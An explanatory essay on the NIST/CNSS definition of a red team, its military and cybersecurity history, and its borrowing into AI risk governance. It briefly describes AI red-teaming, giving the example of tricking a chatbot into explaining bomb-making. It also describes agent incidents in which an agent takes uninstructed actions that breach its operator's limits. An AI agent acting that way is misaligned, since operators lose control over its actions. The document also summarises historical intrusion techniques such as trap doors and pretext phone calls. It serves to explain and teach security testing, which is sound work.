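# The NIST definition of a red team and its transfer from cybersecurity to AI risk governance

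## What is a red team, and who defines the term?

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would, so that the organisation can find and fix weaknesses in its defences. The name comes from US military exercises during the Cold War, in which red stood for the Soviet side and blue for the American side. Computer security specialists later adopted it. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists a definition written by the Committee on National Security Systems, a government body. From 2018 on, AI developers, agencies and lawmakers began to speak of "red teaming" AI systems such as chatbots, and the meaning of the term widened.

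### An attack on a payroll

Brannock Freight, an invented company, runs lorries and employs 900 people. Its managers worry that somebody could get at the payroll records, which hold bank details and home addresses, so they hire a red team of four to try.

Before the attack starts, the managers and the team have to agree on who the team will pretend to be. They choose a criminal gang that wants to redirect wages into its own accounts. The gang can write convincing emails and buy stolen passwords, but it has nobody inside the company and will not enter the building. This description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do is called a threat model. If the managers had worried about a resentful payroll clerk instead, the team would have started with a working login, and the company would have learned different things.

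NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry defines these rules as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a security test, and that give the testers authority to carry out defined activities without seeking further permission. Without such an agreement, the team would be committing crimes. Brannock's rules allow fake emails to office staff but put the dispatch system, which routes the lorries, off limits. The team must stop once it has opened a dummy record that the finance director has planted among the real ones.

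Brannock's own security staff are the defenders, or blue team, in the more common of the term's two official senses. Only the finance director and the head of IT know about the exercise in advance, and they act as the white team, or referees. Under NIST's *White Team* entry, this group enforces the rules, judges the results and makes sure the exercise does not disrupt the defenders' real work. The term can also mean the few people who know of an unannounced attack in advance and make sure it stays within its limits. Brannock's two managers do some of both jobs.

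On the third day, an accounts clerk types her password into a copy of the company's login page. The team uses that password to open a shared drive, finds the payroll system's password in a spreadsheet there, and opens the dummy record. The company's monitoring software raised two alerts during the intrusion, but both went to an analyst who was on holiday.

The clerk's password worked without a second check, somebody had kept another password in a spreadsheet, and nobody was covering for the analyst. A better firewall would have fixed none of these problems, but all three are weaknesses in security posture, which the team was testing. NIST's *security posture* entry covers people, hardware, software and policies, as well as the ability to manage the defence and react as the situation changes. Its *red team* entry makes the posture of a whole enterprise the target, so the lack of cover during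 the analyst's holiday counts as a finding.

### Scans, penetration tests and audits

Brannock could have bought a vulnerability scan, a cheaper service that automatically searches a company's machines for known weaknesses, such as a payroll server that lacks last month's security update. NIST's *Vulnerability Scanning* entry describes it as a technique for identifying hosts (machines on a network), their attributes, and their associated vulnerabilities. The scan produces a list of weaknesses but doesn't show whether an intruder could use any of them to reach the payroll.

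In a penetration test, the testers exploit the weaknesses they find to see how far an attacker could get and which data or business processes would suffer. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes recommended security controls, uses this exploitation to distinguish a penetration test from a scan, and warns that people often use the two terms interchangeably. At Brannock, a penetration test might cover only the payroll software. The testers might well have its source code, since they need not pretend to be outsiders. Under one of the seven definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors work from all available documentation, including design documents and manuals.

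The line between a penetration test and a red-team exercise is harder to draw, because testers exploit weaknesses in both. According to CIS, a red team focuses on adversary emulation, copying the methods of a specific adversary, or category of adversaries, to see how the organisation would withstand them. Yet another of NIST's seven definitions of penetration testing has evaluators mimic real-world attacks with the tools that real attackers use, which is close to what a red team does. NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems lists red-team exercises as an enhancement of penetration testing. SPARTA's *CA-8(2)* page, part of a reference site on spacecraft security, reproduces the wording, under which organisations follow rules of engagement while simulating adversaries' attempts to compromise their systems. The discussion accompanying the control, copied in *CA-8 Penetration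 Testing*, distinguishes the two by setting. Penetration testing may take place mainly in a laboratory, while a red-team exercise can give a fuller assessment under real-world conditions.

The official definitions overlap, so the label on a contract is a poor guide to what a client is buying. The question the client wants answered is a better guide. A penetration tester at Brannock finds out whether someone can break the payroll software, while the red team finds out whether this particular gang could reach the payroll records by any route the rules allow, and whether anyone at the company would notice.

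An auditor takes a requirement, such as a rule that managers must review access to the payroll every quarter, and looks for evidence that the company follows it. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) lists finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance as two different purposes of technical security testing. Brannock could pass its audit and still lose its payroll, because no rule mentioned spreadsheets. It could also repel the red team but fail the audit because it had not held an access review in years.

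### NIST, the Committee and the AI centre

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988, according to the *NIST* page of the IEEE, an engineers' association. Its mission is to support American industry through measurement, standards and technology, and it describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. It issues standards and guidance but cannot license an AI company, fine it or order it to withdraw a product. Others can make NIST's documents binding. Federal law requires government agencies to apply some of its security standards to their own computers, and any customer can write a NIST guideline into a contract. But an AI developer does not break any NIST rule by using its own definition of "red team".

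The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) has a narrower field and more authority within it. Its members, officials from across the US government, set security policy for national security systems, the government computer systems that handle classified information or serve intelligence work, military command and weapons. CNSS also keeps a glossary, CNSSI 4009. An earlier edition, the *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary*, applied to all federal departments, agencies and supporting contractors that handled classified or controlled unclassified information or connected to a national security system. In the covering letter to another edition, CNSS said it wanted a common vocabulary for the people who protect government information, and it asked for comments as old terms "fall into disuse or change meaning".

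The Committee treats AI as one more reason to defend government computers, but does not regulate it. A presidential order (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Committee 30 days to prioritise cyber defence, under a heading about upgrading American systems for advanced AI.

"The NIST definition of a red team" is shorthand for a Committee definition that NIST lists in its *Glossary*. The *Glossary* gathers terms from NIST publications and from CNSSI 4009, which is why a civilian standards agency's website has a definition written for military and intelligence networks. According to a notice in the *Glossary*, readers should not treat its entries as "official" or "preferred" for any particular sector, except for some that come directly from laws and similar texts.

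NIST has a separate centre for advanced AI, which was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in spring 2026, as on NIST (2026) slides from that March. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the centre's current name, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign systems, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

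The agreements give the centre's staff access that outsiders would not otherwise have. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after a model's release. The centre also writes guidance. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from the help of an AI system.

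### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

The centre's new name follows from Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

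The federal term "superintelligence" can mislead, because in the technology industry it usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The statutory definition behind the federal term is much broader and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, which would include a program that recommends films. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces an initiative as the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

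NIST has posted a notice that it is updating its communications to include the new term, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Wiley also warns that federal wording may drift away from the wording of international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. "SI red-teaming" in a federal text from late 2026 concerns the same class of systems as "AI red-teaming" in one from 2024.

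### What there is to test, and who answers for it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It is trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write computer code. An AI application is a product built around a model. Suppose Brannock sets up a chatbot to tell customers where their parcels are. The application consists of the model, the company's instructions to it, a link to the parcel database and perhaps a filter that blocks abusive replies. The same model can behave well in one application and badly in another, so testing the model alone does not show whether Brannock's chatbot is safe for customers to use.

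An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. Brannock, for example, might let its chatbot rebook deliveries and issue refunds, working through several steps without a person approving each one. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's centre wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. It also distinguishes cybersecurity incidents from incidents that an agent causes, a distinction that does not arise with an ordinary payroll system. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. When an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits, the agent is the source of the incident, and there may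 be no outside attacker.

Risk governance determines who in a company decides what to do about risks. It assigns people to identify them, gives someone the authority to accept a risk or pay to reduce it, and holds someone accountable for the outcome. NIST's general cybersecurity framework has functions called "Govern" and "Identify" for this work. NIST, NSA and CISA place both among the preparations an organisation makes before any incident.

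A red team can identify a risk and show how serious it is, but it has no authority to accept one. The company needs to arrange beforehand how it will handle the team's report. CIS asks companies to document how penetration test findings will be passed on internally, to fix weaknesses according to a set policy on priorities, and to check their defences again after each test. One of its measures is the percentage of defences needing a change that the company has changed.

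The report goes to Brannock's head of IT, who can take the password out of the spreadsheet the same day. Requiring a second check at every login will cost money and annoy the drivers, so the finance director makes that decision. If she puts it off until spring, she has accepted the risk on the company's behalf. If wages then go missing in February, she and the board will have to explain why to 900 employees.

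## How did red teams enter government computer security?

The practice of having one's own people play the enemy is about two centuries old, and the name "red team" is about sixty years old. The Pentagon did not use such a team against its own networks in a large exercise until 1997. Explanations of where the colours came from are partly guesswork, but the people who attacked military computers left detailed reports, some of which the government has since declassified.

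### Red and blue

In 1824 a Prussian lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, showed the army's general staff a war game called Kriegsspiel. Two sides, one with blue blocks for its troops and one with red, fought on a large-scale map by writing orders. An umpire moved the blocks, rolled dice to settle the fighting, and told each side only what its soldiers could have seen. Prussian infantry wore blue, so blue was the obvious colour for the home side. Other armies copied the game after Prussia's victories over Austria and France, and American officers were playing versions of it by the end of the 1880s.

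Much of the later red-team exercise already appears in the Prussian account, including an opponent played by colleagues, a referee and the two colours. But that account does not fit what red meant in America. Between the world wars, US planners gave each country a colour. The United States was blue, Japan was orange, and the British Empire was red. Red came to mean the Soviet side only later, when it also matched the flag. In their own exercises, Warsaw Pact armies were red and their opponents were blue.

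The phrase "red team" seems to date from the early 1960s. Examples in histories of the term include simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US military, and a red team and a blue team that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara set up to explore which company should win a contract for an experimental aircraft. These examples come mostly from later retellings, so the decade is more certain than any particular first use.

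The form of the game probably came from Prussia, but the term "red team" dates from the Cold War. The only link between Reisswitz's red blocks and McNamara's red team is their resemblance. Nobody in the aircraft case was pretending to be a Soviet general, so the term already covered arguing about a decision as well as playing an enemy.

### Tiger teams and the attack on Multics

By the early 1970s, many people could use one large computer at the same time, but the US military did not trust these machines to keep users' files separate. A user with clearance for Secret material might find a way to read Top Secret files. The services therefore used separate machines for different levels of secrecy. An expert panel thought this might be costing the Air Force $100 million a year.

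Groups of specialists, known as tiger teams, tested government computer systems by trying to break in. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974), both Air Force officers, describe their own attack on Multics, an operating system that ran on Honeywell computers. The Air Force wanted to know whether users with different clearances could safely share Multics at its Pentagon data centre.

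Between March 1972 and June 1973, working on it less than half the time, the evaluators looked for one weakness each in hardware, software and procedures. They developed each attack on a machine at an Air Force research centre in Rome, New York, then tried it on another at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They also tried to work as a foreign agent would, taking or changing sensitive data without the maintenance staff noticing. This approach can fairly be described as "adversary emulation", although the phrase was not yet in use.

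To test the hardware, they wrote a program called the subverter, which ran once a minute and tried operations the machine should block. While experimenting with it, they found an unusual sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its permission check. Honeywell told them informally that engineers had introduced the fault in a modification at MIT and then made the same change to every other machine.

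One of the software attacks exploited the gap between checking an address and writing to it. When a user's program requested that the privileged core of the system store some data, a checking routine first followed the user's pointer to see whether it led to a permitted address. Karger and Schell built a pointer whose target changed each time the system followed it. The checking routine reached a permitted address and approved the request, but the core then followed the same pointer to a forbidden address and wrote the data there.

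That was enough to undo most of the procedural controls. They could change the identity the system had recorded for them and become any user, including the administrator. They could alter the dates that showed when somebody last used a file. They also copied the password file, but thought it had little value, since an intruder who can read the best-protected file on a machine can probably read everything else. They noted that a password mattered more to somebody who was still outside the system.

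Finally they installed a trap door, a hidden way back in that would still work if somebody repaired the original weakness. It opened to anyone who supplied a secret 72-bit key. They also described a trap door in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, which could reinsert itself whenever anyone recompiled the system. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made that idea famous in a lecture ten years later.

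The defenders performed poorly. One attack failed because the officers used an outdated listing of the code. The failed attack crashed the MIT machine, but the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not secure against a deliberate attacker, though it was better designed than its competitors. They judged that with improvements it could serve people who all held at least a Secret clearance, so long as none of them was malicious. According to Multicians, a website on the history of the system, the pointer attack led two MIT researchers to propose hardware changes, and Honeywell built them into its next machine, the 6180, which checked such requests automatically. The Air Force data centre bought five large Multics systems.

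The same website reports that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180. This is weak evidence that none existed, because a well-made back door would be hard to discover. Karger and Schell had argued in their introduction that a tiger team can show that weaknesses exist but cannot prove that there are none. They wanted designers to make the part of a system that enforces security small enough to prove correct.

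The report is excellent evidence about this one test because it contains the attackers' own code. Karger and Schell reissued the text with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later*, but left out the original listings. The report is less useful as evidence about tiger teams in general. The two officers complained that managers were reluctant to release details about systems such teams had broken into, so most reports had a restricted circulation, and Multics may look unusual mainly because the public can read about it.

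The report is connected to later red teams by its methods and by skills that remained useful on later machines, though it does not present its authors as a red team either. Edward Hunt, in a history of the government's penetration programmes, argues that analysts who tested shared computers in this way developed expertise that American intelligence agencies eventually used for their own attacks. William & Mary, his university, summarised another of his complaints, that the press and academics worried about lone hackers and ignored published evidence of what states could do with the same tools.

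### The National Security Agency's red team

Other military teams attacked buildings. The Navy's Red Cell, formed in 1984 under Richard Marcinko, a former commander of the special forces unit SEAL Team Six, staged mock terrorist attacks on naval bases. During a 1986 exercise, members of the unit abducted a civilian security chief and held him for about 30 hours. He sued, alleging that they had beaten him. The abduction is an extreme example of what a mock enemy can do when nobody enforces limits on it. Many of the other stories about Red Cell come from Marcinko's own memoir, so they need some caution.

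The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's own, had a red team on its defensive side. In *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, a book extract, the journalist Kaplan (2016) writes that the team routinely probed new hardware and software before the Defense Department bought it. Karger and Schell did similar work for the Air Force. The NSA team did its most sensitive work in a room known as the Pit, behind two combination-locked doors. Kaplan does not say in the extract when the team began. The team was offering what it called "adversarial network services" to the rest of the Defense Department by the time Popular Mechanics published *Inside NSA Red Team Secret Ops With Government's Top Hackers*.

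Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, who became the NSA's director in 1996, had heard that the hackers always won the earlier, smaller exercises against Air Force and Army units. He wanted to run one against the whole military command.

### Eligible Receiver 97

Eligible Receiver was a series of exercises that tested how the Pentagon handled a crisis. Most participants got no advance notice. Minihan spent a year getting permission to build the 1997 exercise around a computer attack. According to Kaplan, the NSA's lawyers relied on a 1990 presidential directive, which allowed tests on military computers if the defence secretary agreed in writing. William Perry, the defence secretary at the time, gave his written agreement.

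Kaplan counts 25 attackers, all from the NSA's red team, who played North Korean and Iranian hackers trying to get the United States to lift sanctions. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, a guide to the declassified records, also lists Cuba. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* includes the CIA, the FBI and the State Department in the red team too. The magazine probably confused the attackers with the exercise as a whole, since Martelle describes an NSA red team facing defenders from several agencies.

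The team could use only equipment and software that anyone could buy or download. Richard Marshall, the NSA lawyer who helped design the exercise, told Security Magazine that he had to persuade the attorney general, Janet Reno, that it would not bring down the internet or break the law. In Kaplan's account, Marshall had to approve every step the team took. The exercise was so secret that the NSA's own security staff began investigating Marshall as a possible spy because of his odd hours and frequent encrypted calls.

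The exercise ran from 9 to 13 June 1997. The team did break into Defense Department computers, but its attacks on electricity and emergency telephone systems in eight cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu were simulated, though based on weaknesses that analysts had assessed, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of declassified briefing slides. Popular accounts often say incorrectly that the team seized control of city power grids.

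The priority targets included the National Military Command Center, which would pass on a president's orders in wartime, and the headquarters responsible for the Pacific, space, transport and special operations. The attackers read, changed and deleted data, interrupted email and cut off telephones. According to Kaplan, they hacked into the command centre on the first day. Many computers had no password, and others had "password" or "12345". Team members also searched rubbish bins for passwords. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate was harder to enter, so a team member rang its office, said he was from the IT department, and got the existing password from the person who answered.

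Kaplan writes that the red team penetrated the entire defence establishment's network in four days, and Security Magazine gives a figure of more than 35 government networks without a source. The Joint Chiefs' slides use the more modest phrase "many computer systems". That wording is the safest, although the Joint Chiefs had some reason to be embarrassed and may have understated the extent. The slides do support Kaplan on the main points, including the common hacker tools and the poor security habits, but his reporting is the source for the telephone call and the rubbish bins.

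Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, later estimated that it had done about 30% of what it could have. But the NSA was hardly a neutral tester, because weeks before the exercise Minihan had been asking John Hamre, the Pentagon's incoming deputy secretary, for a bigger budget to deal with this same danger.

The team also found real intruders. Kaplan traces them to French internet addresses and calls them foreign spies. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director at the time, confirmed to Security Magazine that the team had found spies, and that most people reacted with disbelief. Their nationality is less certain, because an intruder can route an attack through computers in another country.

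Records released since 2015 show that the exercise involved more than the hacking it is known for. The scenario also included a hijacked ship and hostages at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii. Martelle points out that Kaplan's account omits these physical events. Much of the paperwork is still redacted, and some of it is public only because Michael Sare, the captain who led the red team, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

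### What the Pentagon changed

The Joint Chiefs' slides give as much space to the defenders' organisational weaknesses as to their technical ones. Nobody was coordinating the defence of the department's networks, and staff had little ability to notice an attack or work out who was behind it. In his notes, *Observation Report*, Byron, a Marine general on the Joint Staff, worried about how to tell a string of crimes from an attack on the country, since the answer decided whether the police or the military should respond. He also criticised the exercise's designers for giving his policy planners nothing to do. When the planners tried to raise the wider consequences, colleagues dismissed their attempts as irrelevant.

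According to Kaplan, Hamre heard the results, asked a room full of generals who was in charge of fixing the problem, and found that nobody was.

Repairs began at once. According to the declassified June 1997 slides *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, the NSA had already given about 80% of its list of weaknesses to the agency that ran the networks, and technical staff were visiting the headquarters the team had attacked. The slides also propose using red teams in later exercises to check that the fixes worked. Sobczak (2015), who obtained some of the records, reports in *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* that restoring the systems took months.

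The larger change came in December 1998, when the department set up a joint task force to defend its networks. Through a series of reorganisations, the task force became part of what is now US Cyber Command. The department also sped up plans for an alert scale for computer attacks, modelled on the one for war. In February of that year, real intruders had broken into military computers, and for a time officials feared a coordinated attack connected with operations in the Persian Gulf. The FBI traced the intrusion to two 16-year-olds in California. The Joint Chiefs recorded that the episode, codenamed Solar Sunrise, had confirmed the findings of the exercise. The exercise therefore led to the task force a little less directly than Martelle writes, and it's hard to know whether it would have been enough without the intrusion.

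Opinions differ on how long the lesson lasted. Marshall thought the department had acted on some of the findings and postponed others for policy and financial reasons. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told Sobczak that a loud alarm clock doesn't stop anyone from going back to sleep. One scholar had called Eligible Receiver a myth that worked without proof. That complaint was reasonable while everything was secret, but it is harder to sustain now. The National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) announced the release of another report on the exercise. That report showed that the technical staff was shrinking while its field of work was growing.

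### Two kinds of red team after 2001

People who pay for a red team may be tempted to restrain it if it embarrasses them. In August 2002 the senior mentor to the enemy side in a very large war game wrote a secret memorandum, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), about limits on his side's freedom of action. He thought these limits could distort the judgement of the military concepts that the game was supposed to test. The government declassified part of the memorandum in 2024. Lin described a similar practice in network exercises, where organisers often start again with tighter limits on the red hackers if they win too quickly. He did not think this unreasonable, since thousands of other people have come to train, but someone who reads only the final report may never learn how much damage the hackers could have done.

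After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some officials wanted red teams to imagine what an enemy might do. They believed that the government had failed to do this, and an intrusion test would not have helped. That week, the CIA's director, George Tenet, set up a small group called the Red Cell to write deliberately unconventional analysis. In one memorandum, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, the group considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

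The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, officially endorsed this wider sense of the term in a 2003 report on the department's red teams. The board counted adversary stand-ins, devil's advocates and other sources of independent judgement as red teams, and urged the department to use more red teams. The following year, the Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, where students learned to question a plan from inside a commander's staff. They might ask the planners to imagine that the operation had already failed and to explain why.

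It is difficult to show whether such people improve decisions. When an officer talks a general out of a bad assumption, nobody can observe how the original plan would have turned out, so the officer has no evidence comparable to the photographs of password lists that Sare could bring to his briefing.

Network red teams became more regular and more tightly controlled. The *Information Assurance* chapter of the Pentagon test office's report for the 2003 fiscal year describes preparations to measure network security during exercises, with a planning checklist and teams to collect and analyse the results. Testers could then compare one year's exercise with the next.

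The Defense Department also began to require approval for its red teams. Under a manual that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issued in 2013, a cyber red team needs two approvals before it works across the department's networks. The NSA certifies that the team is competent, and a military command, first Strategic Command and later Cyber Command, accredits it to operate. Approval matters because an unskilled team could damage a system that troops depend on, and because defenders who detect an intruder need a way to find out, through the few people who know, whether it is a red team. Certification does not oblige anyone to fix the weaknesses a team finds, a problem that auditors later took up.

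An officer from Fort Leavenworth needed no such licence to question a plan, because he was not breaking into anything. By the 2010s, "red team" could mean a group that broke into systems or one that questioned plans, and people who work on AI have borrowed from both. Trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb resembles the NSA team's work. A meeting to consider how a new model might hurt people its designers had overlooked is closer to what the Army taught.

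## What does the NIST definition say, and who wrote it?

The NIST definition of a red team is a two-sentence entry in NIST's online *Glossary*. The entry defines a red team as a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's" capabilities for attack or exploitation against "an enterprise's security posture". The team's objective is to "improve enterprise CS" (almost certainly cybersecurity) by "demonstrating the impacts of successful attacks" and by showing what works for the defenders, or blue team, "in an operational environment". The entry's only source is the 2022 edition of the CNSS glossary, CNSSI 4009.

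### Why people credit NIST

NIST does not claim the definition as its own. In its notice about the *Glossary*, NIST warns readers against treating entries as "official" or "preferred" and asks them to cite the source publication instead of the website. NIST also doesn't write new definitions for the *Glossary*. For example, it will add "super intelligence" only once one of its final technical publications defines the term.

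According to the notice, readers should also understand each definition in the context of its source, which for the red-team entry is government security. In its 2003 edition, CNSS excluded routine payroll, finance and logistics systems from its definition of a national security system, so even a federal agency's payroll would not normally count as one. Brannock Freight's payroll is even further from that context. But the wording of the red-team definition doesn't limit it to government, so a company can use it unchanged.

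NIST has reprinted the Committee's definitions for years. Kissel (2013) copied the red-team entry word for word into a NIST report, *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms*, and cited CNSSI 4009 as the source. Kissel compiled the report in response to numerous requests for a single list of security terms, and thanked the Committee's working group for encouraging NIST to include its definitions. An earlier revision (Kissel, 2011) also drew on the Committee's glossary. NIST withdrew the report in 2019 and now sends readers to the online *Glossary*.

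Somebody who finds the definition on NIST's website will probably credit NIST, and few people outside government have heard of CNSS. Crediting NIST is slightly misleading because it suggests that a civilian standards agency considered the alternatives and chose this wording. It also leaves out which edition is being quoted. NIST has an older version of the text on another page, so two people can both quote "NIST" accurately and give different wording.

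### Five editions

CNSS does not say who wrote individual entries. Its members submit terms, and a Glossary Working Group reviews them. The Committee's secretariat is at NSA headquarters, and NSA directors Michael Hayden and Keith Alexander signed the 2003 and 2006 editions, respectively. The NSA, whose red team broke into the Pentagon's computers in 1997, was therefore close to the drafting, but that doesn't prove that its hackers contributed.

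In the foreword to a later edition, CNSS (2015) said it preferred definitions from authoritative publications and called those without a source "organic". The red-team entry has no source, so it is apparently the Committee's own work. The Committee borrowed NIST's definitions of "adversary" and "penetration testing".

The red-team entry dates from May 2003 at the latest. The previous edition of the glossary came out in September 2000.

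| Edition | What a red team is | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | "Independent and focused threat-based effort by an interdisciplinary, simulated adversary" | to "improve the security posture of ISs" (information systems) |
| June 2006 | "Interdisciplinary group of individuals authorized to conduct" such an effort | "improving the security posture of information systems" |
| April 2010 | "A group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's" capabilities | to "improve enterprise Information Assurance" |
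| April 2015 | As in 2010, with "Cyber Red Team" as another name | to "improve enterprise cybersecurity" |
| 2022 | As in 2010 | to "improve enterprise CS" |

In 2003, a red team was defined as an activity. In 2006, CNSS redefined it as an authorised group of people. Both definitions covered exposing and exploiting weaknesses in information systems.

The largest change came in 2010. CNSS wanted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the civilian agencies to share one glossary. In the foreword to that edition, it also listed as a goal a "broader enterprise perspective vice [instead of] a system perspective", and the red team's target accordingly grew from information systems to the whole enterprise. The red team's job expanded to include showing what worked for the defenders. The edition also added an entry for the blue team, which had none in 2003 or 2006.

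The same revision dropped two requirements found in the 2003 and 2006 definitions: that a red team's work be independent, and that its members come from several disciplines. Under the current wording, the people who built an organisation's defences can attack them and still call themselves a red team. CNSS gave no reason for this cut. It may have removed the adjectives to save space, since "economy of words" was one of its criteria for a good definition, but independence is an odd requirement to drop from a definition of testing.

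The change from "Information Assurance" to cybersecurity was mostly one of terminology. Information assurance was the US government's older name for keeping information confidential, accurate and available, and the Defense Department had largely replaced it with "cybersecurity" in 2014. Apart from that substitution and the extra name, the 2015 entry is identical to the 2010 entry. The Committee also renamed its glossary, but left the old title, *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary*, above the first page of terms.

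### What the words require

Under the NIST definition, a red team is a group of people, so a program that attacks a network by itself is a tool of the team, however capable it is. One tester working alone would satisfy most clients but does not fit the literal wording.

The people need authorisation, which excludes a well-meaning stranger who breaks in and then reports the vulnerability. The entry does not specify who can give it. Brannock's managers can approve an attack on Brannock's own computers, but if another company hosts the payroll, they need that company's consent as well. The word "organized" adds less, though it probably excludes two clerks who guess passwords over lunch with their manager's permission, since they have no plan and no division of work.

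The team must also imitate an adversary, which CNSS defines in its 2015 edition as any individual, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. The adversary only has to be "potential", so the team can imitate a gang that steals wages even if the gang has never heard of Brannock. If the payroll software rounds everyone's wages down by mistake, there is no adversary, and looking for such mistakes is ordinary quality testing.

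Read strictly, the definition requires the team to emulate the adversary's capabilities. The Center for Internet Security goes further, describing red teams as copying a specific opponent's methods. A team that used the gang's tools but chose its own targets could satisfy the Committee's wording, but Brannock would learn less about the gang.

The distinction in "attack or exploitation" seems to come from military usage, in which an attack disrupts a network and exploitation quietly collects information from it. The distinction makes little practical difference here, because the 2010 CNSS entry for "attack" already includes attempts to collect information.

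The target is an enterprise's security posture, which excludes testing a single product in isolation. The NSA team's 1997 attack on the Pentagon's networks fits this wording well, but Karger and Schell's attack on the Multics operating system in the 1970s fits it poorly because they were testing a single system. Their attack fits the 2003 and 2006 wording better. An AI developer that tests a model before anyone uses it is in much the same position as Karger and Schell.

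The team must aim to improve security, partly by showing what a successful attack would do. Brannock's team opened a dummy payroll record, which is more likely to persuade a finance director than a list of servers that lack updates. The team also has to show which defences worked. If Brannock's team left the two unread alerts out of its report, the company might buy new monitoring software when it only needed somebody to read the alerts. A team can meet the definition even if security doesn't improve, because other people are responsible for the repairs.

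All this has to happen in an operational environment, among people doing their usual work. A laboratory copy of Brannock's network would not have reproduced an analyst's absence on holiday. The grammar leaves some doubt about whether "in an operational environment" applies to the attacks as well as to the defence, but a team can hardly test working defenders with attacks that take place somewhere else.

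The definition omits several things that people associate with red teams. It does not require secrecy, surprise or a written report, and it does not mention rules of engagement, which have their own entry in the *Glossary*.

### The Homeland Security version

CISA, the cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security, runs a careers and training website called NICCS, which has a lexicon called *Explore Terms*. The lexicon's red-team entry is a shortened form of the Committee's definition. It uses "a group" instead of "a group of people" and "cybersecurity posture" instead of "security posture", and it omits the sentence about the team's objective.

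Without that sentence, the definition no longer requires the team to aim at improving anything, to show the effects of an attack or what works for the defenders, or to work in an operational environment. A group that broke in and told nobody how it did so would still meet the definition. "Cybersecurity posture" also sounds narrower, and a reader might conclude that physical weaknesses such as unlocked doors are outside the team's scope. The short version is adequate as a quick explanation of the term, but it would be a poor basis for a contract because the client could not use it to insist on a useful report.

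### NIST's own definition of an exercise

NIST's own definition, from its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, describes the *red team exercise* rather than the team. The exercise is a simulated attempt "to compromise organizational missions or business processes" in conditions that reflect the real world. It should give a comprehensive assessment of the security capabilities of the organisation and its systems.

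Brannock's mission is to deliver parcels. An attacker could stop the lorries by corrupting the dispatch system without reading any confidential records, and a test for stolen data alone would miss that danger. Brannock's red team did not test for this because its rules put the dispatch system off limits. The exercise would still qualify, because paying wages is a business process.

The control is narrower than the definition, since the text SPARTA reproduces mentions systems but not missions. The control ends in a blank, which each organisation fills with red-team exercises of its choice. An agency that filled the blank with a single afternoon of deceptive phone calls might comply with the control's wording.

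The discussion that accompanies the control mentions missions again. According to the copy in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, the exercises extend penetration testing by examining an organisation's security and privacy posture and its ability to defend itself. The team may attack technology or deceive people. The rest of the discussion, in *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, gives emails, telephone calls and looking over somebody's shoulder as examples of deception, and recommends testers who know how current adversaries work. Privacy was added later. The older wording on STIG Viewer's *CA-8 (1) Independent Penetration Agent Or Team* page says that organisations use the exercises to improve security awareness and training, without mentioning privacy.

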